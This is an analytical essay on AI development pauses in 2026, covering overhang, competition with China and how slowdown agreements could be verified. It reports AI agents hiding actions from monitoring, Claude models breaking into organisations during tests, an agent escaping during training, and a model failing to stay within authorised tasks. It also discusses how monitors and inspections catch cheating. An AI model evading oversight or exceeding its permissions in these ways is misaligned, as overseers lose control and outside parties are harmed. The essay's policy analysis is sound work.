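Outsiders had some reason for doubt. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

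### The record of pauses in 2026

Anthropic also stopped some of its work in August. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during such evaluations.

Competitors kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported xAI's release of Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Bloomberg reported an experimental version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash on 21 August. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause.

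| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who checked the fixes | Rivals' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | RL on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI | Grok 4.6, experimental V4 Flash |
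| Anthropic, August | Probably the break-ins during tests | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks for RL | No outsider known | Grok 4.6, experimental V4 Flash |
| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape during training | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days | OpenAI, using its own agents | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
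| Anthropic, November–January | A higher internal standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and all current products | At least six weeks | No outsider known | Gemini 4 Neon |

Developers also held back finished models in 2026. The cost of doing so depends partly on what else a company has to sell.

| Model | Reason for holding it back | What customers could use instead |
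|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | Anthropic's other models, and Mythos 5.2 from November |
| Anthropic's Model 2, August | Rising risks from more capable models | Anthropic's existing models |
| Meta's Muse, by September | Safety and security concerns | Meta's earlier models |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised tasks | GPT-6 Astra |
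| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from its launch | Its power | Three later Gemini 4 models |

Of these, GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that a bad test result can stop a release. KTVU reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but dropped the plan after its own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI lost less than it might have, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November, OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 Sol, which Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* mentions in a comparison with Google's new model. GPT-6.2 Sol isn't necessarily more capable than the withheld model, despite its higher number.

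Google's restraint is harder to assess. Punto Informatico calls Argon the most powerful of the Gemini 4 models and reports that only selected organisations can use it, through the Fairwind Program. Google also shelved an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it is unclear whether safety was a reason. Google is not known to have paused any training for safety reasons in 2026.

### Anthropic's six weeks

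Anthropic's delay is unusual because no incident forced it. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models. It therefore put off pretraining until January.

Mathur reports that Anthropic is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own and improving its pretraining data and RL environments. Before it uses a significant new training method, it will assess whether the method makes models less safe or harder to monitor.

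The staff moves may set Anthropic back more than the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams to alignment and security indefinitely, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Those people would otherwise be making models more capable, and the loss of their work could continue long after pretraining restarts. But Anthropic has not published how many people remain on capabilities work, so outsiders can't tell what share of that effort it has given up.

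The delay does not fully halt progress even on the next model. Amodei explains in footnotes, which Rojas quotes, that smaller-scale research continues and will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". If researchers recovered two of the six weeks, for instance, the next model would arrive four weeks late.

Even six weeks is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. If its pace has doubled in a year, as METR estimates for well-specified tasks, a six-week halt to all progress would still leave Anthropic advancing about 1.8 times as fast over the year as before.

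The 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with capabilities research is similarly modest. It is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum Amodei wants the law to require, and it doesn't cover work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. It is still much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic carried out in February before opening Mythos Preview to widespread internal use. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time.

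Scripps News reports that Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models. That pause may already be over, because Rojas describes it as lasting only until the company had improved its misuse classifiers. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so its customers had seen little sign of a slowdown.

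### What Google released in the meantime

Google launched four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Argon came first, at the very end of September or on 1 October, followed by Carbon and Hydrogen, and then Neon on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Neon as a cheaper model with frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents and third on a broader intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Coding is one of Anthropic's most important markets, so Google was putting pressure on Anthropic at about the time Anthropic chose to wait.

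The releases do not show that Google was careless. Google says Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, and it is offering the cybersecurity version only to trusted defenders. Nor are the releases evidence that Google sped up because Anthropic had slowed down, since all four models came out before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Google may have learned of the delay from Anthropic's October prospectus, but the models must have been far along in development by then.

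Google was also probably moving more slowly than four launches suggest. The models belong to one family and differ partly in price and speed, so Google probably did not train four new generations from scratch. Still, the releases show that a developer that waits can lose customers to a rival that keeps launching models.

### How much the restraint cost

Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI and Anthropic both say slowing down has been expensive. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. Neither company has published a figure for the cost.

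There are good reasons to believe the developers, because they have given up more than they would have needed to for good publicity alone. OpenAI's two pauses stopped important training for a total of 25 days in less than three months, and its new monitoring uses computing power that could have gone to research. Anthropic is moving some of its best engineers away from the work that keeps it competitive.

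Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. By contrast, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a scenario in which a pause costs the company perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, and managers look for the cheapest fix that will let them resume. One day's share price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it and investors could have learned of a delay from the prospectus. But the rise suggests they thought the company could afford a six-week delay, though they might have reacted very differently to one of six months.

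The pauses warrant some scepticism because they were short, the companies judged for themselves when to end them, and managers could reverse them at any time. OpenAI decided in August that its safeguards were good enough to restart its largest run, and an agent got past some of them within a month. Anthropic has not published the standard it must meet in January, so if it starts on time, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met a demanding standard or quietly relaxed it.

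Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real. Anthropic may just have finished pretraining one set of models and might have spent these weeks on post-training them anyway. The prospectus is evidence against this, since it described a delay weeks before Amodei's essay, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. But it does not show how Anthropic is using the computing power it had set aside for pretraining.

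Outside evaluators could help settle such questions, but they may not see enough. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that the companies did well to let embedded evaluators in but have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The restraint developers showed in 2026 was probably real but limited. They gave up weeks of progress, and in one case a planned launch, when they could have carried on. But these were mostly decisions managers made at the time, not ones a rule required. They are better evidence that the companies' current leaders take some dangers seriously than that they would stop for as long as safety required.

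### What would show whether the promises hold

Anthropic's decision in January will be informative only if outsiders know what the company was trying to achieve. Before then, it could publish its requirements for security and alignment and let an embedded evaluator report whether it has met them. If Anthropic missed the requirements and extended the delay while Google or OpenAI pulled ahead, that would be strong evidence that it will show restraint even at a real competitive disadvantage. If it missed them and started anyway, the sceptics would be right. Starting on time would not count against Anthropic if the evaluator confirmed that the work was complete.

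An evaluator could also check whether the delay is genuine, using the original schedule to see when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and computing records to see how it used the reserved chips instead. If it immediately switched them to post-training another frontier model, the delay would have slowed Anthropic by much less than six weeks.

The public will have some evidence of whether OpenAI's pauses slowed it down, because the company has started to publish its progress in perplexity over time, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. If the pauses did slow it down, the improvement should flatten around August and September or arrive later than expected from the earlier trend. But training takes months, so an 11-day pause may be too short to see.

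The most revealing case would be a company that fails its own safety test after losing its lead. Anthropic's current policy would no longer require it to delay, and OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. A developer that still paused would be doing more than it has promised. As far as is publicly known, no company that paused in 2026 was in this position.

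## Whether a pause would leave the world safer when it ended

A pause could do harm even if everyone kept to it. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would leave alignment researchers with outdated models, make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and push research underground or into countries with looser rules.

Belrose had in mind the pause she thought governments were most likely to adopt, in which some Western countries stop, others carry on, and chips keep improving everywhere. She also opposes a worldwide pause, because a body powerful enough to enforce one might become a permanent global tyranny. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, shares some of that worry about concentrated power in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He still thinks the world should try hard to gain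 the ability to slow down, because otherwise it would have no plan if survival required more time.

Belrose puts the burden of proof on people who want a pause. Readers of Belrose's guest post on the forum LessWrong replied that AI should not get the same benefit of the doubt as most technologies, which carry almost no risk of catastrophe. They also said the main question is whether other countries would join a pause.

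### How big the jump could be

Overhang is the easiest of these harms to quantify. Belrose notes that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, AI systems would run 16 times as fast after a ten-year pause, even without better software. After a one-year pause, they would run only about 32% faster. Most of the overhang from a short pause would come from companies buying more chips and researchers finding better training methods.

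Forecasters often combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table shows how much effective compute a developer could use on the day a one-year pause ended, counting the largest run before the pause as 1.

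| What the pause covers | Available at the restart | Without a pause | Time behind the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 15 | 15 | None |
| Large runs and growth in chip stocks | 3 | 15 | 7 months |
| Large runs and chip growth, with research at half pace | 1.7 | 15 | 10 months |

If a one-year pause stops only large training runs, a developer can make a full year of progress in one jump when it ends. Freezing chip stocks as well reduces the jump to the threefold gain from better algorithms. Also halving the pace of research reduces it to the square root of three, or about 1.7 times. The pauses that leave the smallest jump also delay AI the most.

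The inputs are uncertain, especially the gain in algorithmic efficiency, for which estimates vary widely. If algorithms became only twice as efficient in a year, the steps in the first two rows would be 10-fold and twofold; if they became ten times as efficient, 50-fold and 10-fold. The fivefold figure for growth in training compute may also be too high for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects that growth to slow as projects take longer and investors wait to see returns.

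The table also treats chips and research as separate, although researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments, so halving the growth of computing power also halves growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If that is right, a freeze on chips would slow research without a separate rule, and the results in the second row would be closer to those in the third. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about algorithms is contestable.

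In each of these cases, a developer that resumes after a pause at most catches up to where it would have been without one. It could get further only if the pause made chips or algorithms improve faster than usual, for example because researchers who could not train large models worked harder on efficiency. So overhang alone can't make a pause harmful. A critic also has to argue that a sudden rise in capabilities is more dangerous than a gradual one to the same level, that the wrong developer will make the jump, or that researchers will have learned less by the time it happens.

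### Whether developers would catch up

A dangerous jump has two requirements, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI. First, the limits on training have to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around them. Second, developers have to be able to return quickly to the path progress would have followed without the limits, instead of continuing at the old speed from where they stopped. Stein-Perlman expects the outcome to fall somewhere between a quick return and continuing at the old speed, but doesn't know where.

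A full catch-up is doubtful because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. A run of 10^28 operations would probably go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, and they help with research. A paused developer gets less of all these, so the 15-fold step in the first row is best read as an upper limit.

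There is little historical evidence for a large jump either. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where an outside event stopped progress, which then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest he found was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. Once private builders could get those engines, the record rose very quickly from 1963 to 1965, but the surge ended just short of the earlier trend.

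Heninger suggests several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary stop to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with strict guidelines the following year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. A ban also drives away investors and students. AI is one of the biggest markets for advanced chips, so chip makers would probably improve the chips more slowly during a pause.

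A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. This is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record. Heninger's explanations also fit a ban of several years better than a short pause. Investors showed little alarm at the stops of 2026, so money and staff would probably still be available after a pause of a few months.

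### Restarting in steps

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps. When progress is gradual, each model is only a little stronger than the last, and developers can use the models they have already tested to help align the next. In a 15-fold step, they would skip all the models in between.

A gradual restart would restore some of those models. A regulator could divide the step into four, each allowing developers about twice as much effective compute as the last, with three months of testing after each. Capabilities would then grow at roughly their old pace and stay about a year behind the old path. Belrose objects that a phased restart can't fully solve the problem, since developers would still gain access to hardware faster than they would have without a pause. She is right if the aim is to catch up, because returning to the old path within a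 year would require a 225-fold increase in effective compute, or two years of progress in one. But the regulator could choose to leave capabilities a year behind that path.

A careful schedule for lifting the limits would be hard to keep because developers would own chips they were not allowed to use for training. The more chips they owned, the more they would gain from an early end to the limits, and the harder they would lobby for one. Belrose also expects pressure to end a pause all at once as countries outside it begin to catch up. A careful schedule is therefore much more plausible if the strongest rivals are following it too.

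### Who would be ahead afterwards

If some developers pause and others don't, a less careful developer may take the lead. Belrose predicts that governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to take advantage of it, and that the researchers least concerned about safety would go to work for companies in those countries, perhaps remotely.

Chinese developers are about seven to nine months behind American developers. If American developers made no progress for a year and Chinese developers held their present pace, the Chinese developers would take the lead after seven to nine months and finish the year three to five months ahead. But some of that pace comes from copying American work. Without new American models to learn from, Chinese developers would need to maintain about 58% to 75% of their present pace to draw level by the end of the year.

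ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would probably keep its lead applies to measures milder than a complete stop, such as limits on computing power. Each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the computing power behind the last one, so even a large cut in computing power causes a fairly short delay. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so losing half of it sets a developer back by only about three months. A complete stop is riskier, though Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, doubts that China would push the frontier much further even if it caught up.

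Stein-Perlman points out that loss of leadership and overhang are partly alternatives. A developer that can jump back to its old path after a pause loses little of its lead in the end, while one that can only resume at its old speed loses the full length of the pause but makes no dangerous jump. A critic therefore can't count both harms in full for the same developer. A rival could still do a lot of damage in the months when it was ahead, even if the paused developer later regained its lead.

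The more a pause improves safety, the greater the risk of losing the lead it can justify. In a hypothetical case, the chance of disaster is 20% without a pause. With a pause, it falls to 15% if a careful developer is still in front at the end, but rises to 30% if a careless rival is. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. If the pause lowers the risk only to 18% when the careful developer stays in front, the chance of losing the lead has to be below one in six.

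A single company is in a weaker position than a country, because its closest competitors may be only a few months behind. Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead, where a developer slows down while it is still ahead, from dropping out, where it accepts falling behind. A developer that drops out can put more resources into safety research and publish the results, but its rivals decide whether to use them.

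### What researchers would fail to learn

Belrose's objection about alignment research was strongest when she made it. She argues that researchers learn to make AI safe by observing failures, correcting them and trying again, and that a pause would have limited them to studying GPT-4 and weaker models. She cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a warning. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study then, so they worked mostly on theory, much of which she thinks was useless or misleading.

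Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He asks its advocates, "what would you do with the extra time?" and compares studying the alignment of models that could not yet act coherently in the world to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

Later events support Belrose on this point but count against her optimism. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how hundreds of agents would behave while attacking another company, because GPT-4 could not have run such an attack. But she also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially better aligned, and took this as a sign the field was doing well. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that good behaviour in a weak model is a poor predictor of how its successors will behave. Building those successors faster would have revealed the problem sooner but left less time to solve it.

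A pause now would not return researchers to the conditions of 2020 because, as Rodriguez notes, they could keep studying current models even if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow. But they could not observe failures that appear only in more capable models. This limitation would matter little at first, while researchers still had a lot to learn from current models, and would matter more the longer the pause lasted.

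A pause could make matters worse if its rules hindered safety research. Belrose considers alignment and capabilities work almost inseparable, since the technique that made language models follow instructions also made them more useful. If researchers needed government approval for every experiment that might improve a model, safety work would slow down too. Carlsmith sees the same problem in the strictest proposals, which can block the safety research they are meant to allow time for.

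### Research that goes out of sight

Belrose expects a pause to create illegal laboratories that would rent chips abroad and care less about safety than the companies they replaced. Companies that obeyed a ban on training large models could also become more secretive, continuing to improve their algorithms but no longer publishing the results, partly to be ready for the restart. If chip stocks were frozen, a government might expect training to resume smoothly because developers had no more hardware than before, even though better algorithms could let them train with three times the effective compute.

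A pause that covers only releases hides even more, because developers keep training stronger models. Stein-Perlman observes that it also denies the public much of the chance to prepare for those models. By the end of the pause, a developer might have a model several generations ahead of anything outsiders had seen.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. This would leave little for secret experiments, and customers would benefit. But it would also give companies a reason to keep buying chips, which would be available for training when the pause ended.

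### What the extra time would buy

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is time before models reach critical levels of capability, and a year's pause doesn't necessarily provide a year of that kind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much different measures would delay dangerous capabilities:

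| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, while research continues | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with capabilities research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |

Eli Lifland stresses that the range around the longer waits is wide, and thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. Still, in the first row, the delay Anthropic chose would yield less than a tenth of its length, because the pause covers one activity and leaves the others running. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of recursive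 self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Stein-Perlman thinks time is worth most shortly before models become very dangerous, because researchers then have the most capable models to work with and the clearest idea of the problem. A pause that ends before this period might not lengthen it, and might even shorten it slightly. That favours waiting, but nobody knows exactly when the period will begin. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes handling this uncertainty with a limit that rises over time, which a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

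Developers could also waste the pause. Suppose a company devotes 10% of its research effort to safety. If it pauses for a year and changes nothing else, it gets one ordinary year of safety work. If it also moves half of its other researchers and computing power to safety, the share rises to 55%, or five and a half times as much effort. The results would not grow in proportion, because people need time to learn a new field and some work has to happen in sequence. But the shift to safety would probably matter more than extending the pause by a month or two.

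AI could increase the amount of safety work much further. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research essential because human researchers are too few and too slow, though he adds that automated researchers would need time too. In August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten chosen alignment failures. This encouraging result gives some support to Amodei's belief that there is useful work to do on today's models, and that some of it could go quickly.

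Reducing a known failure is easier than finding one that nobody has noticed, and success on ten chosen failures does not test the ability to find others. It also does not show that the same fixes would work on a much more capable model, or on one that was trying to hide its faults. People would also have to check the automated researchers' work.

Lifland doesn't expect a year or two to be enough, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years while they build the means to develop AI safely.

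### When a pause should end

A pause could end on a fixed date or when developers meet a safety standard. A fixed date is clear and reassures companies that the stop is temporary, but it can arrive before the safety work is finished. A safety standard avoids this, but the pause could continue for decades if the standard were impossible to meet. The pause could also end early if a court struck it down, a new government repealed it or a rival's breakthrough caused alarm. Heninger thinks temporary bans are more likely to last too long than to end too early, because the people strong enough to win a ban are usually still there to defend it when it is about to expire.

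Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would instead set thresholds in advance for dangerous forms of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and computing power to other work, such as spreading the use of existing AI.

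Combining an end date with a standard seems better than using either alone. A pause could have a short first term that regulators extend if developers fail specified tests. One test might check whether monitors catch misbehaviour that independent researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Developers that passed could double effective compute, then repeat the tests on the stronger model before doubling it again. Independent evaluators would need to see unpublished research as well as finished models to tell how large the next increase would be.

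A pause is most likely to help if it covers internal training and the growth of chip stocks, and if every developer that could overtake the participants also takes part. Safety researchers would also need continued access to the best existing models and much more computing power than they have now. A company that stops only its largest training run for a year, while still buying chips and improving its algorithms, meets almost none of these conditions. If it then resumes all at once, the pause may have done little for safety and made the next jump in capability larger.

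## Whether an agreement to slow down could be checked and enforced

An agreement to slow down can fail because one participant cheats, or because one wrongly suspects another of cheating and breaks the agreement first. Inspectors therefore have to deter cheating and quickly reassure honest participants that others are complying.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that a party gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability q. It does at least as well by complying if

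qL ≥ (1 − q)G, which means q ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose a government would gain G = 10 by cheating undetected and lose L = 30 if caught. To deter it, inspectors would need at least a 25% chance of catching it. If L were only 10, they would need a 50% chance. If the government believed that cheating would bring a decisive military advantage, G might be 300, and inspectors would need a 91% chance with L at 30.

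The longer a violation takes, the more chances inspectors have to detect it. With a 5% chance of detection each month, they would catch a six-month violation about 26% of the time, but a two-month violation only about 10% of the time. If AI speeds up its own development, violations would take less time and the same inspections would catch fewer of them. Inspectors also have to detect a violation while the other parties can still respond.

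An agreement to slow down can collapse if countries suspect each other of cheating, even when all of them are complying. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where mutual restraint is worth 10 and winning alone is worth 2, a country should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. If winning alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be at least 50%.

More sensitive inspections may not give parties confidence that others are complying, because they can raise false alarms. Suppose that 5% of parties cheat, and an inspection raises an alarm for 90% of cheats and 10% of honest parties. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If a second, independent inspection also raised an alarm, the chance that the party was cheating would rise from 32% to 81%. An agreement should therefore include time for a second check before anyone retaliates, although a country that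 fears losing within weeks may not want to wait.

### Counting chips and data centres

Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. An H100 chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them use more electricity than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and power companies know who is buying the electricity. By contrast, MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and these use less electricity than 20 homes.

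Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. This becomes harder as China develops its own supply, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they can buy under licence because they are trying to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

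Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The United States acted against both the renting and the smuggling in November. Inspectors could trace the rented chips through customer records, but even an honest count would miss the smuggled ones.

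Even 7% of a country's chips could be a serious gap if they were hidden. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 70,000 of them. At 40% of their top speed, the hidden chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about ten hours and match the computation used to train GPT-4 in just over eight days. A run of 10^27 operations, 50 times as large as GPT-4's, would take about 14 months. A rule that only stops the largest runs is therefore much easier to verify than one that would keep new models below GPT-4.

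### What the chips are doing

An inspector who has found a data centre still has to work out whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers with a permitted one, since the same chips can do both. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights and records the data and code. An inspector later picks a segment of the training at random, starts from one saved copy, repeats the calculations and checks that they produce the next copy.

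Random checks can be very effective even if they cover little of the work. If a developer has falsified 1% of the segments in its records, an inspector who checks 300 segments at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. But a developer might leave the forbidden work out of the records, so the inspector also needs an independent way to tell how much work the chips did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to checking compliance without exposing either side's secrets. They include security features built into chips, separate devices attached to chips, and programmes that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. For example, an attached device could record the data moving between chips, and a sealed computer that both sides trust could repeat a sample of the chips' work. Using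 several approaches together would make it harder to cheat by defeating just one.

Baker and his co-authors think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker. They also warn that governments could abuse such monitoring to concentrate power. The missing equipment is probably a larger obstacle in the near term, because a government that wanted an agreement in 2027 would have to rely mainly on people, paperwork and physical inspections.

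Reinforcement learning is harder for an inspector to detect than pretraining. In pretraining, large numbers of chips constantly exchange data, which gives the inspector a pattern to look for. A model undergoing reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look like ordinary customer use, so the inspector would have to check whether the results were later used to change the model's weights.

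Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. An AI system inside a sealed facility might read a company's records and report only whether the company had broken a rule. But both governments would have to trust the system, and they would be most likely to need such an agreement when they did not trust AI.

### What embedded evaluators could check

An evaluator embedded in an AI company could find out whether staff are using an unreleased model to build its successor, which satellite images cannot show. The evaluator would check which models employees can use, which jobs those models are running and when each job began. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps with capabilities research is a good candidate for this kind of check, because an evaluator could compare the date training finished with the date the model was first used for that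 research.

Amodei has let evaluators into Anthropic voluntarily, but an agreement would need evaluators that a company could not remove for reporting a violation, and a regulator for them to report to. Access to records may not be enough if AI agents can hide some of their actions from monitoring, as METR and Redwood found OpenAI's agents could.

Evaluators are more promising for an agreement between American companies than for one with China. Beijing seems unlikely to give American evaluators an employee's access to DeepSeek, as does Washington to give Chinese evaluators the same access to OpenAI. Each country could appoint its own evaluators, but the other would have to trust that they were independent.

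### Measuring capability with perplexity

Companies could instead agree to limit how capable their models become, but they would need a common measure of capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, drops the minus sign and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions.

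Pachocki reports OpenAI's scores on its own internal code. The last column converts them into the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
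| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but new abilities appeared along the way. Pachocki thinks perplexity will remain useful after today's tests become too easy for models, partly because using it doesn't require predicting which abilities will appear next. He also fears that AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than it improves monitoring. He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they have reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

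He acknowledges four problems with his measure. Companies use different training and test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any practical task. It also misses gains made outside pretraining, notably from step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

A drop in error from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum possible error were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30. Because the minimum is unknown, regulators could badly misjudge how much a model had improved.

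Another problem is that the error per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 20. A company that divides the passage into 25 tokens would report an error of 0.8 per token, while one that uses 20 longer tokens would report 1.0. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, but it would not remove the effect of training on different data.

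The most serious flaw in a perplexity limit is probably that it misses gains made outside pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

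PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Diario TI reports that Amodei has welcomed the measure as a step toward a common scale, and that outsiders cannot verify figures based on OpenAI's private code.

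An independent evaluator could solve some of these problems by testing every company's models on the same collection of new, secret text. A limit would give developers a reason to make their best model look worse or to submit a weaker one. The evaluator would therefore need to test the weights that staff actually use, and to measure both perplexity and what the finished model can do.

Even then, companies would have to agree on the limit and the milestone. Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

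### Ideas and small experiments

Better training methods are much harder to detect than new data centres, because researchers can work on them in small experiments and keep the results to themselves. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve as much after three years as one of 2.7 × 10^25 can today. That is slightly more than GPT-4 used, so a model within MIRI's limit could by then match GPT-4. A limit on operations would therefore have to fall over time to have the same effect.

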